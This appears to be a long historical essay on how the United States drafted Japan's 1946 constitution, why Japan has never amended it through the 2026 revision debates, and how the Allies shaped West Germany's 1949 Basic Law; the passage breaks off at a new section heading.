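Back indoors, Whitney told the ministers that MacArthur had protected the emperor from demands for a war crimes investigation but was not omnipotent, and that the new constitution would make the emperor "practically unassailable". He said it would also bring the end of Allied control closer, and that accepting it was the conservatives' last chance to stay in power. MacArthur did not require the ministers to sponsor the draft, Whitney said, but if they refused, MacArthur would put its principles before the people himself, well ahead of the coming general election.

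The threat to take the American draft directly to the Japanese public made sense only if the public was likely to prefer it. Gibney thinks it was, and the hostile press reaction to the leaked Japanese draft suggests the same. In Cuba the Americans could threaten only to prolong the occupation, but in Japan they could also threaten to bypass the politicians. Appealing to the public is a more respectable way to override local self-interest, although no referendum tested whether MacArthur had judged public opinion correctly.

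Whitney left some room for bargaining. He said the ministers need not accept every clause, as long as they kept the basic principles.

### Hiding the authorship

As the meeting ended, Yoshida asked the Americans to keep the matter secret. Whitney replied that secrecy protected the ministers, and falsely denied that it was for MacArthur's benefit. As Elkins and colleagues explain, MacArthur needed the draft to look Japanese, partly so that the public would accept it and partly so that the Allies would believe the matter was out of his hands. The ministers did not want to show how little control they had.

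The historians Ray Moore and Donald Robinson call the production of the final text a "conspiracy", and Elkins and colleagues, who rely heavily on their work, describe the story as "one of collusion more than imposition". These descriptions seem right about the secrecy and much of the bargaining that followed. They are less convincing for 13 February, when Whitney presented the ministers with an American draft they had not asked for and gave them no way to keep the system of 1889.

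On 18 February Matsumoto gave GHQ a further explanation of his own proposals, but GHQ would not reconsider. On 22 February the cabinet decided in effect to accept the American draft, and three days later ministers received the complete text at a special meeting. On 26 February, the day the Far Eastern Commission first met in Washington, the cabinet decided to produce a government draft based on the American one.

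Matsumoto wrote this version with Tatsuo Sato and Toshio Irie, two officials of the Bureau of Legislation. GHQ kept pressing them to finish, and the National Diet Library's *Drafting the Constitution of Japan (March 2 Draft)* records that they delivered it in Japanese on 4 March because they had no time to translate it into English. Elkins and colleagues show that Matsumoto had used the translation of the American draft into Japanese to change its substance in the name of style. He left out the preamble and the Diet's role in passing the law that governs the imperial family. He also tried to delete a sentence on the "age-old struggle of man to be free", which Whitney insisted on keeping.

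Sato and the staff of Government Section went through the text together from that evening until the following afternoon. They restored the preamble. In the final constitution, the Diet passes the law governing the imperial family. The government published an outline on 6 March as its own work, with a statement of support from MacArthur. According to the National Diet Library's *Publication of "Outline of a Draft for a Revised Constitution"*, officials had started from the English text and written the Japanese version to fit it.

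Although the American draft banned censorship, occupation censors kept the press from reporting that Americans had written it. Few people were fooled. Gibney quotes a Japanese journalist who said the document "smelled of butter".

### The Allies and the Diet

The announcement surprised both Washington and the Far Eastern Commission. Frederic Eggleston, Australia's representative, complained that MacArthur had praised the draft in glowing terms without consulting the Commission (note to *Legation in Washington to Department of External Affairs*). In London, a minister told Parliament that the American secretary of state had reportedly promised to bring the draft before the Commission (Hansard, *Japan constitutional changes*).

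On 20 March the Far Eastern Commission insisted on examining the constitution before Japan approved it. It also wanted MacArthur to postpone the 10 April election and send an officer to Washington for consultations. The National Diet Library's *Far Eastern Commission Request for Consultation on Japanese Constitution* shows that the election went ahead on schedule and that MacArthur refused to send anyone. MacArthur argued that the Japanese were already discussing the draft widely and freely. Kenneth Colegrove, an American political scientist advising GHQ, said the draft had broad support, but he was relying on conversations with several intellectuals.

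The Commission had its own reasons for wanting a say, but it was right that voters had hardly any time to think about the draft. The Americans later presented the April election as a sort of referendum on the constitution, yet Elkins and colleagues report that few candidates talked about it during the campaign. The election result is weak evidence that the public consented to the text.

In May the Commission adopted three criteria for approving the constitution. The Japanese should have enough time to debate it, they should adopt it in legal continuity with the constitution of 1889, and the process should show that it expressed their free will. MacArthur announced the same criteria on 21 June. Legal continuity required the new text to pass as an amendment to the 1889 constitution, so the emperor, who was sovereign under that constitution, sent the Diet a bill that would end his sovereignty.

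The National Diet Library's *Part 4 Deliberations in the Imperial Diet* traces the constitutional bill's progress. The House of Representatives, which women had helped to elect for the first time, received the bill on 20 June. A subcommittee revised it in closed meetings between 25 July and 20 August, and the House approved it on 24 August by 421 votes to 8. The House of Peers passed an amended version on 6 October. The House of Representatives accepted that version the next day with five votes against, and the emperor promulgated the constitution on 3 November. It took effect on 3 May 1947.

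The Diet made substantive changes to the bill. According to the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries Part 4 Deliberations in the Imperial Diet*, the lower house added a paragraph on the right to a decent life, which the Association and the Socialist Party had both proposed earlier, and a right to compensation for prisoners. But several other amendments match the Far Eastern Commission's *Basic Principles for a New Japanese Constitution* (1946), adopted on 2 July. The Commission wanted a clear statement that the people were sovereign, a prime minister and a majority of ministers drawn from the Diet, and state ownership of the imperial family's property. The House adopted provisions on all of these. GHQ had told the Japanese government to revise the bill along the Commission's lines, so the amendments are weak evidence of how freely the Diet could act.

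### Sovereignty

The Americans conceded least on popular sovereignty. *Constitution of Japan*, the draft by Kades, Hussey and colleagues (1946), made the emperor a symbol of the state who derived his position from the sovereign will of the people "and from no other source". It gave him no governmental powers.

Matsumoto's version referred instead to the people's "supreme will", which made it less clear who was sovereign. This phrase survived the all-night session in March, but the English text of the bill that went to the Diet in June, printed in *Fourth Government Draft* (1946), still had "sovereign will". So Japanese legislators and English-speaking officials were reading different versions of the most important clause.

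Tokujiro Kanamori, the minister in charge of the constitution, used the ambiguity to reassure the Diet. He argued that only the form of government was changing and that the *kokutai*, or national polity, remained as before. By *kokutai* he meant the people's unity in their devotion to the emperor. Kades found the argument very hard to follow and obtained a written explanation. He also asked for plainer wording, and the final article 1, as printed in Kantei's *The Constitution of Japan* (2013), bases the emperor's position on "the will of the people with whom resides sovereign power".

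The clause overrode the interests of the people who had governed in the emperor's name, and it gave ordinary voters a power Matsumoto would have withheld. It also let MacArthur show the Allies that the emperor he wanted to keep was harmless.

### Land and the second chamber

Another article of the American draft gave the state ultimate ownership of all land and natural resources and allowed it to take them in return for fair compensation. Elkins and colleagues attribute this "red article" to the drafters' New Deal sympathies. The Japanese ministers rejected it and the Americans gave way. Matsumoto's business connections gave him an obvious reason to defend private property. Still, the ministers' resistance was a useful restraint, because the article had little to do with disarmament or democracy and the drafters were writing their own politics into another country's constitution.

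The Americans also proposed a single-chamber parliament. Whitney explained that Japan was about to abolish the peerage and was not a federation, so it needed neither a house of nobles nor an equivalent of the American Senate. Matsumoto replied that a second chamber would steady policy, which might otherwise swing from one extreme to the other as parties alternated in power. The constitution as adopted included a second chamber, the House of Councillors.

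When Matsumoto won a second chamber, he gained something the Americans were already willing to trade. The National Diet Library's *A New Bicameral System* records that on 5 February, eight days before the ministers saw the draft, Kades told colleagues that the single chamber could be "an effective bargaining lever" for keeping something more important. Elkins and colleagues treat the change as successful resistance. The Americans insisted that voters elect both houses, which ruled out the imperial appointees in Matsumoto's own plan.

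### Women and foreigners

Sirota wrote the provisions on women largely on her own. She told Gibney she had been disturbed that Japanese women could not choose their husbands, obtain a divorce or control property. Her draft was very detailed and guaranteed, for instance, public assistance to pregnant women and nursing mothers. Kades thought such details belonged in ordinary laws. Sirota answered that the men in government would never pass those laws, and she wept when she failed to persuade him.

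The general principle of equality in marriage survived in the final constitution. The American draft based marriage on the equality of the sexes, on mutual consent "instead of parental coercion" and on cooperation "instead of male domination". Article 24 of the final constitution omits the references to parental coercion and male domination but keeps mutual consent and equal rights for husband and wife. It also requires laws on divorce, property and inheritance to respect the equality of the sexes.

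The guarantee of equality between the sexes is the best example in the text of outsiders overriding local self-interest. The ministers and officials who revised the draft were men who benefited from the old family law, and the United States gained little from changing it. Sirota was not copying American law, since the US Constitution had no equal-rights clause. The idea was not wholly foreign to Japan, because the Association had proposed sexual equality in general terms, but Matsumoto's summary did not include it.

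Foreigners living in Japan lost explicit protections as the American draft was revised. The draft had made all "natural persons" equal before the law, banned discrimination by national origin and promised aliens equal protection. In *Aliens and the Constitution* (2007), Wetherall traces these words through successive drafts and finds that the cabinet, committees and Diet replaced every specific reference to natural persons, national origin and aliens. The guarantee of equality now covered *kokumin*, a word for Japanese nationals. Foreigners kept some protection because some other articles still applied to any "person".

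The change mattered most to Koreans and Taiwanese, who had come to Japan as subjects of its empire and had no vote in the April election. Government Section had criticised Matsumoto's proposals in February for leaving aliens "entirely unprotected", but then accepted a text that removed most of the protection its own draft had given them. Wetherall blames the haste of the whole process, though politics probably contributed. No group of Japanese voters was likely to campaign for these residents' rights, and MacArthur did not need to protect those rights to save the emperor or satisfy the Allies.

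### Article 9

MacArthur's instructions ruled out war by Japan even for "preserving its own security". Kades struck out those words because he thought it impractical to forbid a nation to defend itself. Under the American draft, Japan still renounced war and the use of force in disputes with other countries, and it could never have an army, navy or air force.

Nobody has established who first proposed the clause renouncing war. MacArthur later wrote that Shidehara had suggested it, and Shidehara said the same. In *Japan's Peacemaker*, an interview in Kyoto Journal, a scholar who has studied the question dates the proposal to a private meeting between the two men on 24 January 1946. Gibney reports that most informed observers credit MacArthur, whose note of 3 February contains the clause.

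The claims that Shidehara proposed the renunciation of war call for caution. MacArthur wanted people to see the constitution as Japanese, and Shidehara had presented the draft to the public as his government's own. On 8 February, two weeks after the supposed proposal, Shidehara's minister sent GHQ a text that kept the armed forces. When MacArthur urged Shidehara later that month to take moral leadership by renouncing war, he objected that other countries might not follow, according to *Who Is the Author of Article 9 of the Constitution of Japan?*. That objection would be odd if the idea had been his, although he might have wanted a statement of principle and been surprised by a binding ban on armed forces.

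Pacifism had support in Japan. The National Diet Library's *Renunciation of War* notes that some members of Matsumoto's committee had wanted to delete every military provision and make Japan the world's first peaceful country without armed forces. MacArthur had the power to insist on the clause renouncing war, whoever suggested it.

Article 9 served the occupier more directly than any other provision. It permanently disarmed a recent enemy and made it easier for the Allies to accept the emperor's survival. The clause also reflected a desire among many Japanese for permanent peace after a ruinous war. But it restricted how future Japanese governments could defend the country, and the United States accepted no such restriction on itself.

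In the summer of 1946, Hitoshi Ashida's committee in the lower house changed the second paragraph of Article 9, which banned armed forces, by adding an opening phrase that tied the ban to the purpose of the first paragraph. The first paragraph renounced war as a means of settling international disputes, so the addition could be read as letting Japan keep forces for some other aim, such as self-defence. GHQ and the Far Eastern Commission read it that way. The Japanese government at the time did not, because the second paragraph also denied the state any right of belligerency, without which it could hardly fight even a defensive war.

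The Commission responded by asking for a rule that all ministers be civilians. GHQ passed on the demand, and the House of Peers added the rule to article 66. "Civilians" was awkward to translate, and an early version referred to people without military experience before legislators settled on the word *bunmin*. The clause was worth adding only if soldiers might one day return, because every minister would be a civilian anyway in a country that could never have armed forces. It protected Japan's neighbours and also the Japanese, whose pre-war cabinets had included generals and admirals.

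The American military governed Okinawa separately from the rest of Japan, and Okinawans elected no members to the Diet that approved the constitution. The United States could more easily accept a Japan without armed forces while it held bases in Okinawa. The constitution did not apply there until the Americans returned the islands to Japan in 1972.

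## Japan since 1947: why the constitution has never been amended

Japan has never amended the constitution that took effect in 1947. The Constitutional Revision Research Project, which documents the Japanese debate, describes it as the oldest unamended constitution in the world as of 2022. Yet the party that has governed Japan for most of that time has wanted to revise it since 1955.

Under Article 96, at least two-thirds of all the members of each house of the Diet must approve an amendment, and a majority of voters must then accept it in a referendum. Slightly more than a third of either house can therefore stop a proposal before the public votes on it. The constitution of 1889 also required two-thirds in both houses, so the Americans did not introduce the high threshold. But under the old rule the emperor began the process with an order, and voters had no say.

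According to *The Politics of Revision*, by the American think tank CFR, the Diet waited until 2007 to pass a law on how to hold a referendum because one had seemed so distant. No government has yet put an amendment to a vote in either house.

### The drafter changes its mind

Article 9, the ban on war and armed forces, suited the United States in 1946, but within four years American interests had reversed. After the Korean War broke out in June 1950, American troops left Japan for the front, and in July MacArthur told the Japanese government to create a "police reserve" of 75,000 men. In the security treaty the two countries signed in 1951, the United States said it expected Japan to take increasing responsibility for its own defence. In 1953 Vice-President Richard Nixon told an audience in Tokyo that the United States had made a mistake in disarming Japan. The next year Japan turned the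 reserve's successor into the Self-Defense Forces, a military under another name.

After the occupation ended in April 1952, only the Diet and Japanese voters could amend the constitution, so the United States had no means of removing article 9, which it had drafted. Even before then, MacArthur would have found it awkward to demand an amendment, because he had assured the Allies that the constitution expressed the free will of the Japanese people. Shigeru Yoshida, prime minister for most of the years from 1946 to 1954, cited article 9 when the Americans pressed him to rearm faster than he wanted.

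Japanese leaders can still cite article 9 when the United States asks for military help. In March 2026 President Donald Trump asked Japan to help keep shipping safe in the Strait of Hormuz. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who wants to amend the constitution, reportedly told him that article 9 put legal limits on sending the Self-Defense Forces to active combat zones (Financial News, 2026). She also had a domestic reason for caution, because 67 per cent of respondents in a *Yomiuri Shimbun* poll opposed sending ships to the Middle East.

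The United States had written a short-lived interest into a text that it could not later change, and Japanese governments could use that text in arguments with their ally. But the United States kept its bases in Japan and got a Japanese military despite the clause, so the mistake harmed American interests less than Nixon's remark might suggest.

### A bargain between left and right

Conservatives who wanted revision had a majority, but not the two-thirds of both houses needed to propose an amendment. In 1955 they merged two parties to form the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). Shinzo Abe, a later prime minister whom CFR quotes, wrote that the merger was meant to win that two-thirds. In 1956 the Diet set up a commission to study the constitution. The Socialists, then the largest opposition party, refused to take part because they thought the LDP had already decided what the commission should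 recommend. By the time the commission issued its final report, all nineteen legislators on it belonged to the LDP, and nothing came of its work.

Elkins and colleagues explain the stalemate by what each side stood to lose. The left valued article 9 as a guard against a return to militarism. The right cared most about the emperor, whom the constitution had kept on the throne. During the Cold War the Socialists usually won enough seats to block an amendment, though never enough to abolish the monarchy or rewrite the economic system. Proposing a complete revision might have lost them article 9, so they did better to defend the existing text. The LDP disliked article 9 but kept the emperor and stayed in government. The party was also divided between a revisionist wing, led by Ichiro Hatoyama and Nobusuke Kishi, and a wing under Yoshida that was content to leave the constitution alone.

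The theory of self-enforcing constitutions also requires that people resist a leader who breaks the rules. For Elkins and colleagues, the test came in 1960. Kishi, by then prime minister, wanted a revised security treaty under which Japan would do more for its own defence, and opposition members saw this as a threat to article 9. He forced the treaty through the Diet while the opposition was absent. Thousands of people protested, and Kishi resigned. The treaty survived, but his successor, Hayato Ikeda, came from the pragmatic wing of the party.

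The protests are good evidence that Japanese citizens could organise against a prime minister without foreign help. They are weaker evidence that citizens were enforcing the constitution, because many protesters objected to the treaty itself and would probably have marched even if the vote had been conducted properly. Elkins and colleagues also think the new constitution's language helped citizens to police it. It was written in everyday language rather than the archaic legal Japanese of the 1889 text, which made breaches easier to recognise.

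However, self-enforcement better explains why nobody overthrew the constitution than why nobody amended it, because a party that amends a constitution by the prescribed method still keeps to the bargain. The United States has amended its constitution 27 times, and few people conclude from this that it has failed. Japan's constitution went unamended during the Cold War because the Socialists held a veto and wanted to use it.

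That veto disappeared in the 1990s, when the Socialist vote collapsed. The revisionists gained influence inside the LDP, and the new Democratic Party, which included former LDP hawks, began drafting constitutional proposals. In 2008, Elkins and colleagues concluded that the old equilibrium no longer held and that Japan would probably reform the central bargain within a few years.

By 2016 the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and its allies had enough seats in both houses for revision, and Prime Minister Shinzo Abe badly wanted it. In 2018 the party agreed on four subjects for amendment: article 9, emergency powers, upper-house constituencies and access to education. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Abe could not unite his party behind a draft, and he left office in 2020 without submitting one. His failure suggests that opposition seats were not the only obstacle to revision.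 Part of the explanation is Komeito, a party with Buddhist roots that was then the LDP's partner. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Komeito as a brake on constitutional questions for two decades.

### Changing the meaning instead of the words

The LDP may no longer have needed an amendment. In *The Myth of the Imposed Constitution*, the legal scholar David Law (2013) distinguishes a country's written constitution from the rules and understandings by which the state actually operates. Japanese officials have changed those rules without amending the document, by reinterpreting some provisions and declining to enforce others. Law also describes "zombie" provisions, which everyone formally respects but which no longer have any effect.

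Article 9 is the obvious case of reinterpretation. Since 1954 Japanese governments have maintained that the ban on "war potential" does not cover the minimum force needed for self-defence, a reading that the government of 1946 had not adopted. For decades they also said that Japan could not exercise collective self-defence, meaning the use of force to help an ally when Japan is not under attack. In 2014 Abe's cabinet decided that the constitution allowed this, within limits. Komeito broadly agreed, according to the Constitutional Revision Research Project's *New Komeito Party (Komeito)*.

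In 2015 the Diet passed laws to put the new reading into effect. They needed only ordinary majorities, which the coalition had. CFR recounts that tens of thousands of people demonstrated against what they called war bills, but there was no referendum in which they could vote the change down. In 2022 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced that Japan would raise security spending from slightly over 1 per cent of national income to 2 per cent and acquire long-range weapons, and the public reacted much more calmly.

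Reinterpretation and the amendment rule probably reinforced each other. Because the LDP could not get a two-thirds majority, it had reason to pursue its aims through cabinet decisions and ordinary laws. Each success left less to change by amendment. The party's current proposal for article 9 fits this account, because it would keep both existing paragraphs and add a provision on the Self-Defense Forces, which have existed for more than seventy years.

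The ban on armed forces still limits when Japan may fight for an ally, and Takaichi relied on it in her answer to Trump. Reinterpretation has therefore weakened the case for an amendment without removing it.

Voters seem comfortable with the arrangement. Sakaiya (2026), in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*, points out that they broadly support the military build-up but do not share the ruling party's view that article 9 needs amending. Sakaiya nonetheless argues for amending it to defend constitutionalism. The theory of self-enforcement offers one reason to take this argument seriously, since citizens cannot easily agree on what counts as a breach when the constitution forbids the "land, sea, and air forces" that Japan maintains.

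### Was it imposed?

Law's other explanation for the constitution's long life is that nobody really imposed it. MacArthur overrode Japan's leaders but, in Law's view, not its people, who had lost faith in those leaders and wanted substantial change. Law bases this on opinion data from the time. He calls MacArthur's role agenda control, meaning that MacArthur chose which proposal came up for a decision, and the one he chose was more popular than Matsumoto's.

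One explanation is that the constitution has lasted because voters like it, and the referendum rule protects it from politicians who do not. In an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Law rejects the complaint that article 96 makes amendment too difficult. He argues that the proper test is whether the people have wanted a change and been unable to get it, and he found no reliable sign that a majority supported one. In the polls he cited, only a quarter to a third of the public favoured revising article 9.

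The occupation's censorship weakens the evidence from 1946, because people who approved of the draft may have thought it was a Japanese proposal. Their support for its contents was no less real, but it is unclear whether they would have accepted the same contents from the Americans. Law's argument also applies better to popular sovereignty and civil rights than to the constitution as a whole, because people who wanted those could get them only with a permanent ban on armed forces.

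The LDP's revisionists reject the conclusion. They argue that a constitution should express the free choice of the people who live under it, and that Japan could not choose freely under occupation in 1946. Abe saw revision as a symbol of Japan's regained independence. At the party's convention in April 2026, Takaichi called an amendment "by the hands of the Japanese people" a long-cherished goal, according to Zhou of the *South China Morning Post*.

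Japan has been free to amend its constitution since 1952 and has not done so, which can be seen as a choice to keep it. Revisionists answer that the public has never had the chance to approve or reject an amendment, because the Diet has never called a referendum. They add that article 96 lets a minority in one house block a referendum indefinitely, and that this article is part of the constitution whose authority they dispute. Tsuneo Kitamura, an LDP member of the upper house, made a version of this argument in November 2026, when he called it "extremely abnormal" that nobody had yet consulted the people on whether revision was necessary.

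Law and the revisionists therefore disagree about what to infer from eighty years without an amendment. Law's view is better supported for most of that period, because polls did not show a majority that wanted an amendment and was blocked. After 2016, the opposition was not solely responsible for the lack of an amendment, since the LDP and its allies had enough seats to call a referendum and did not. Abe may have feared losing it. Still, the revisionists are right that the absence of a vote is weaker evidence of consent than a vote would have been.

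### Takaichi's attempt

Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025. Komeito left the coalition that month, and the LDP made an agreement with the Japan Innovation Party, which wants to go further than the LDP on article 9. In the lower-house election of 8 February 2026, the LDP alone won 316 of the 465 seats, six more than the two-thirds that an amendment needs in that house. Its partner won another 36. The main opposition group, the Centrist Reform Alliance, fell to 49. Lower-house members of Komeito and the Constitutional Democratic Party had formed it weeks earlier.

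The election gave little mandate on constitutional revision. During the campaign, the Japanese news agency Jiji Press reported in *2026 POLLS* that candidates had hardly debated the issue. Candidates had also paid little attention to the American draft in the April 1946 election.

The upper house is a serious obstacle. Jiji Press' *Gap Remains in LDP over Constitutional Revision* (2026) put the ruling bloc 46 seats short of two-thirds there. Two-thirds is 166 of the 248 seats, so the bloc had about 120. The Democratic Party for the People, an opposition party that has offered to cooperate on emergency powers, held 22 seats after the 2025 upper-house election, and the nationalist party Sanseito held 15. If both voted with the government, it would still need nine more votes from independents, very small parties or Komeito. Yang Ki-ho, a professor of Japanese studies, told The Korea Times (2026)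 that the next upper-house election is not until July 2028.

The ruling parties also disagree about what to propose. The LDP would leave article 9 intact and add its sentence on the Self-Defense Forces. According to Jiji Press' *LDP, JIP Apart over Revision of Article 9 of Japan’s Constitution* (2026), the Japan Innovation Party would delete the article's second paragraph, provide for "national defense forces" and allow collective self-defence without the current limits. An LDP official doubted that the public would accept this.

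The LDP has therefore put an emergency clause first. In a major disaster or an armed attack, the clause could extend legislators' terms and let the cabinet issue decrees with the force of law. The coalition agreement calls for a draft by the end of March 2027. LDP members of the upper house instead want to prioritize undoing the merger of four thinly populated prefectures into two constituencies. They hope this will attract opposition votes, because the issue matters to other parties too.

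Both proposals have respectable justifications, since an earthquake can make an election impossible and a small prefecture may want its own representative. But they would also let legislators stay in office longer and give some of them safer seats, as one would expect from Elster's account of self-interested framers. Jiji Press' *PM Takaichi Vows to Advance Discussions on Constitutional Revision* (2026) reports that Takeshi Shina of the Centrist Reform Alliance proposed discussing the emergency clause together with limits on the government's power to dissolve the lower house. The amendment rule the Americans left gives the opposition enough power to insist on such a pairing, although the opposition can just as easily use that power to block a useful change.

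Public opinion has moved toward Takaichi, though less than the headline figure implies. In May 2026 Jiji Press interviewed 1,172 people for its annual survey, published as *TOKYO REPORT* (2026). Of these, 53.2 per cent favoured revising the constitution and 26.5 per cent opposed it, compared with 46.4 and 30.5 per cent a year earlier. Law had not found such a majority. Opinion on article 9 was more evenly split, with 42.2 per cent for amendment and 38.6 per cent against, a gap that could be due to chance in a survey of this size. When people chose from a list of other possible changes, only 21.9 per cent picked an emergency clause, while 28.5 per cent picked free education.

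The reason for an amendment also affects public support for it. In a Kyodo News poll published in April, 64.4 per cent of respondents opposed revising the constitution to send forces to the Strait of Hormuz (Unseen Japan, *What Japan Thinks*, 2026). Zhou reports that observers expect Washington to welcome a revision. However, a proposal that looked like a favour to Washington would probably be the hardest kind to pass.

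By the 80th anniversary of promulgation, on 3 November 2026, the government had little more than an outline of an emergency clause. Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) reported that the Diet's commissions had made no notable progress toward a draft amendment. The LDP had not pressed ahead with a drafting committee, although its coalition partner wanted one. When the coalition first suggested such a committee in April, the Communist legislator Kimie Hatano accused it of "imposing constitutional revision on the public", in the words of Jiji Press' *Japan Ruling Bloc Proposes Constitutional Amendment Drafting Panel* (2026). Revisionists have long complained that the Americans imposed the existing constitution on Japan.

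About 14,000 people rallied outside the Diet on the anniversary to defend the constitution, according to *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The upper house's commission met the next day, and Kitamura complained about the lack of a vote. Hiroyuki Konishi of the Constitutional Democratic Party replied that the constitution's principles were universal, implying that it does not matter who wrote them. Taku Yamazoe, the Communists' policy chief, said that revision was not a priority for the public.

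Takaichi has said that she wants a proposal in sight by the LDP's next convention, which the party has brought forward to February 2027. A citizens' group that rejects the reinterpretation of article 9 plans to have about 60 volunteers write a new version of the article and to hold a mock online referendum on it in January.

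## West Germany 1948–49: local drafters under Allied conditions

The Allies left the writing of West Germany's constitution to Germans, whereas in Tokyo American officials had drafted Japan's themselves. The American, British and French military governors said in advance what kind of state they would accept, commented during the drafting, and kept the right to reject the result. They argued with the Germans and with each other, mostly about taxes.

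By 1948 the western powers could no longer agree with the Soviet Union on how to govern Germany. In London that June, they decided to create a state from their three zones, although France was reluctant. The Soviet Union began its blockade of Berlin on 24 June. The Americans and British now wanted to get a West German government working quickly, which gave German politicians bargaining power.

### The terms of July 1948

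On 1 July 1948 the governors, Lucius Clay for the United States, Brian Robertson for Britain and Pierre Koenig for France, handed three papers to the minister-presidents, the heads of government of the western states (*Länder*). These Frankfurt Documents, reprinted in German History in Documents and Images' *Authorization for Convocation of a Constituent Assembly in the Trizone* (1948), prescribed rather little about the constitution itself. An assembly with about one delegate for every 750,000 people was to meet by 1 September to write a democratic constitution "of federal type" that protected the states, gave the central government adequate authority and guaranteed individual rights. If the governors found no conflict with these principles, they would let each state hold a referendum, and the constitution would take effect once two-thirds of the states had accepted it. The other two papers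 invited proposals for new state boundaries and listed powers that the Allies would keep, among them foreign relations, reparations and disarmament.

The minister-presidents worried that founding a western state would make the division of Germany permanent. Meeting at Koblenz from 8 to 10 July, they proposed a "parliamentary council" in place of a constituent assembly and a "basic law" in place of a constitution (*The Koblenz Decisions of the West German Minister Presidents*, 1948, German History in Documents and Images). They also asked the Allies to define their own powers in a detailed statute, and wanted the state parliaments rather than the voters to ratify the text.

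The military governors and the minister-presidents bargained over the document's name and the referendum on 26 July. *U.S. Delegation Minutes of the Meeting between the Western Military Governors* (German History in Documents and Images, 1948) records that Karl Arnold of North Rhine-Westphalia argued that Communists would use a referendum campaign to present the Basic Law as an Allied imposition, and that a third of the states could then defeat it. Koenig answered that the governors would have to consult their governments. Wilhelm Kaisen of Bremen replied that the minister-presidents would rather accept a referendum than lose time. The governors gave way on the name and promised to pass on the objections to a referendum.

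The politicians eventually got their way on the referendum too, partly because Robertson had come to share their fears. *Britain's Influence on the West German Constitution* (Birke 1995), a study based on British files, reports that he warned London in March 1949 that Communists, the far right and Catholic bishops might together hold the "yes" vote to 60 per cent of the electorate, which would not have made "a convincing show". In *The Frankfurt Documents*, the law professor Stefan Kadelbach suggests that the fear may have been unjustified, citing a 1948 survey in which about 95 per cent preferred a free West Germany to communist rule. But people who rejected communism could still have disliked the constitution, so the survey is weak evidence of how a referendum would have gone.

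### Experts, then politicians

A committee of about 35 people met at Herrenchiemsee in Bavaria from 10 to 23 August to prepare for the Parliamentary Council, which opened in Bonn on 1 September. The committee's report ran to several hundred pages and included a complete draft constitution, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Council therefore began with a full German text, six months before the Allies offered any wording of their own.

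State parliaments had chosen the Council's 65 voting members. The Social Democrats (SPD) held 27 seats, as did the Christian Democrats (CDU) together with their more strongly federalist Bavarian sister party, the CSU. The liberal Free Democrats (FDP) held five. Konrad Adenauer of the CDU presided, and the Social Democrat Carlo Schmid chaired the main committee. Birke quotes a British assessment that the large parties avoided majority votes because these would have let the small parties decide.

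The delegates had their own interests, consistent with Elster's account of framers. The Christian Democrats wanted majority voting because they thought they would win the coming election under it, and the Social Democrats opposed it for the same reason. But the two large parties had equal numbers of delegates, so neither could write the rules to suit itself.

Each Allied governor had a liaison office that reported on the Council and tried to influence it. The British office cultivated delegates at dinners and cocktail parties, and Adenauer complained that delegates often misunderstood what they heard there.

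### Requirements the Germans had not seen

The governors also had stricter instructions, which they had not shown to the Germans. The U.S. State Department's *Letter of Advice to Military Governors Regarding German Constitution*, agreed in May 1948, called for a second chamber to represent the states and an independent judiciary to review federal laws. It kept the federal government out of education, culture and local government, and let it raise and spend money only for its own responsibilities. The federal government could set rates for some other taxes, but the states should collect and use them. The governors were to seek all this "to the maximum extent possible" and then judge the constitution as a whole.

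Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, told his colleagues that the Allies had held these details back to avoid seeming to impose a constitution. His memorandum, the British Cabinet's *Germany-Basic Law (Provisional Constitution)* (1949), adds that the draft had diverged very widely from the requirements by November 1948. A British commentary printed with the Military Governors' objections says the published terms were also so general because each power had based its demands on the federations it knew, and the three could not agree on a full list.

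On 22 November the governors sent the Council a diplomatic note (aide-mémoire) that set out the requirements without revealing their source. Clay had admitted to his colleagues that the Germans had an excuse for departing from the requirements, because nobody had properly informed them. The main committee treated the note as a commentary and resolved, with only a Communist voting against, that its members would continue their work as representatives of the German people.

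Clay's political adviser, Murphy, reported in *United States Political Adviser for Germany (Murphy) to the Secretary of State* (1948) that some delegates feared the note would discredit federalism by making it look like the result of foreign pressure. This seems to have happened to some extent. Kadelbach writes that Germans in the early years tended to see federalism as an imposition, although Germany had always consisted of separate states.

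The note also contained two new demands about the civil service, including one that officials elected to the federal parliament must resign their posts. The Council's draft provided for the opposite, according to the British commentary in the National Archives, and this was in line with German practice. Many of the delegates were officials themselves, so the Allies were trying to remove a privilege from which the drafters stood to benefit. A defender of outside supervision would hope for this kind of intervention, but it largely failed. The Basic Law only allowed parliament to restrict officials' right to stand, and German officials who win seats can still return to their posts afterwards.

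### Who would control the money

The parties reached a compromise in early 1949, and the main committee adopted it on 10 February. The Social Democrats accepted the Bundesrat, a second chamber of state government delegates who vote as their governments instruct. In return they kept their main aim, a strong federal role in public finance. Federal authorities would collect the federation's taxes, and the federation could legislate widely on taxation and move money from rich states to poor ones.

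The Allies objected that a state without its own revenue cannot govern itself, whatever its formal powers. The Council's finance experts replied that completely separate tax systems would be inefficient and expensive. They thought the Bundesrat could protect the states just as well, because it could veto any federal finance law that affected them. The French and Americans expected its members to vote by party. Robertson answered that each state's delegates voted as a bloc on behalf of their government. Both sides were partly right, since state governments have often followed their parties in the Bundesrat but have also joined across party lines to defend their revenues.

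Murphy (1949) reports in *The United States Political Adviser for Germany (Murphy) to the Assistant Secretary* that, at a meeting on 16 February, Clay said the Allies could probably get what they wanted only by dictating it. Clay was prepared to accept having no West German government if that was the result. Koenig agreed with all of Clay's criticisms and added several of his own. Robertson conceded that the draft departed from the requirements but thought the departures too small to justify breaking up the German compromise.

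On 2 March the Military Governors gave a German delegation their objections, along with redrafted articles that they wanted the Germans to follow in substance. This brought the governors close to acting as outside drafters. Under their redraft, the states would keep their powers over a long list of subjects unless a single state clearly could not legislate effectively or its law would harm other states. The federation could take as much of certain shared taxes as it needed for its own responsibilities, and the rest would stay with the states "as and where collected".

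Those last words ruled out equalisation between states. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shared tax raises 100 marks a head in a rich state and 60 in a poor one, and that the federation takes half. The rich state keeps 50 marks a head and the poor state 30. Under the governors' text, the federation could not narrow that gap by giving part of the rich state's share to the poor state. This mattered a good deal in 1949, when refugees from the east had crowded into some of the poorest states.

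### What each side stood to gain

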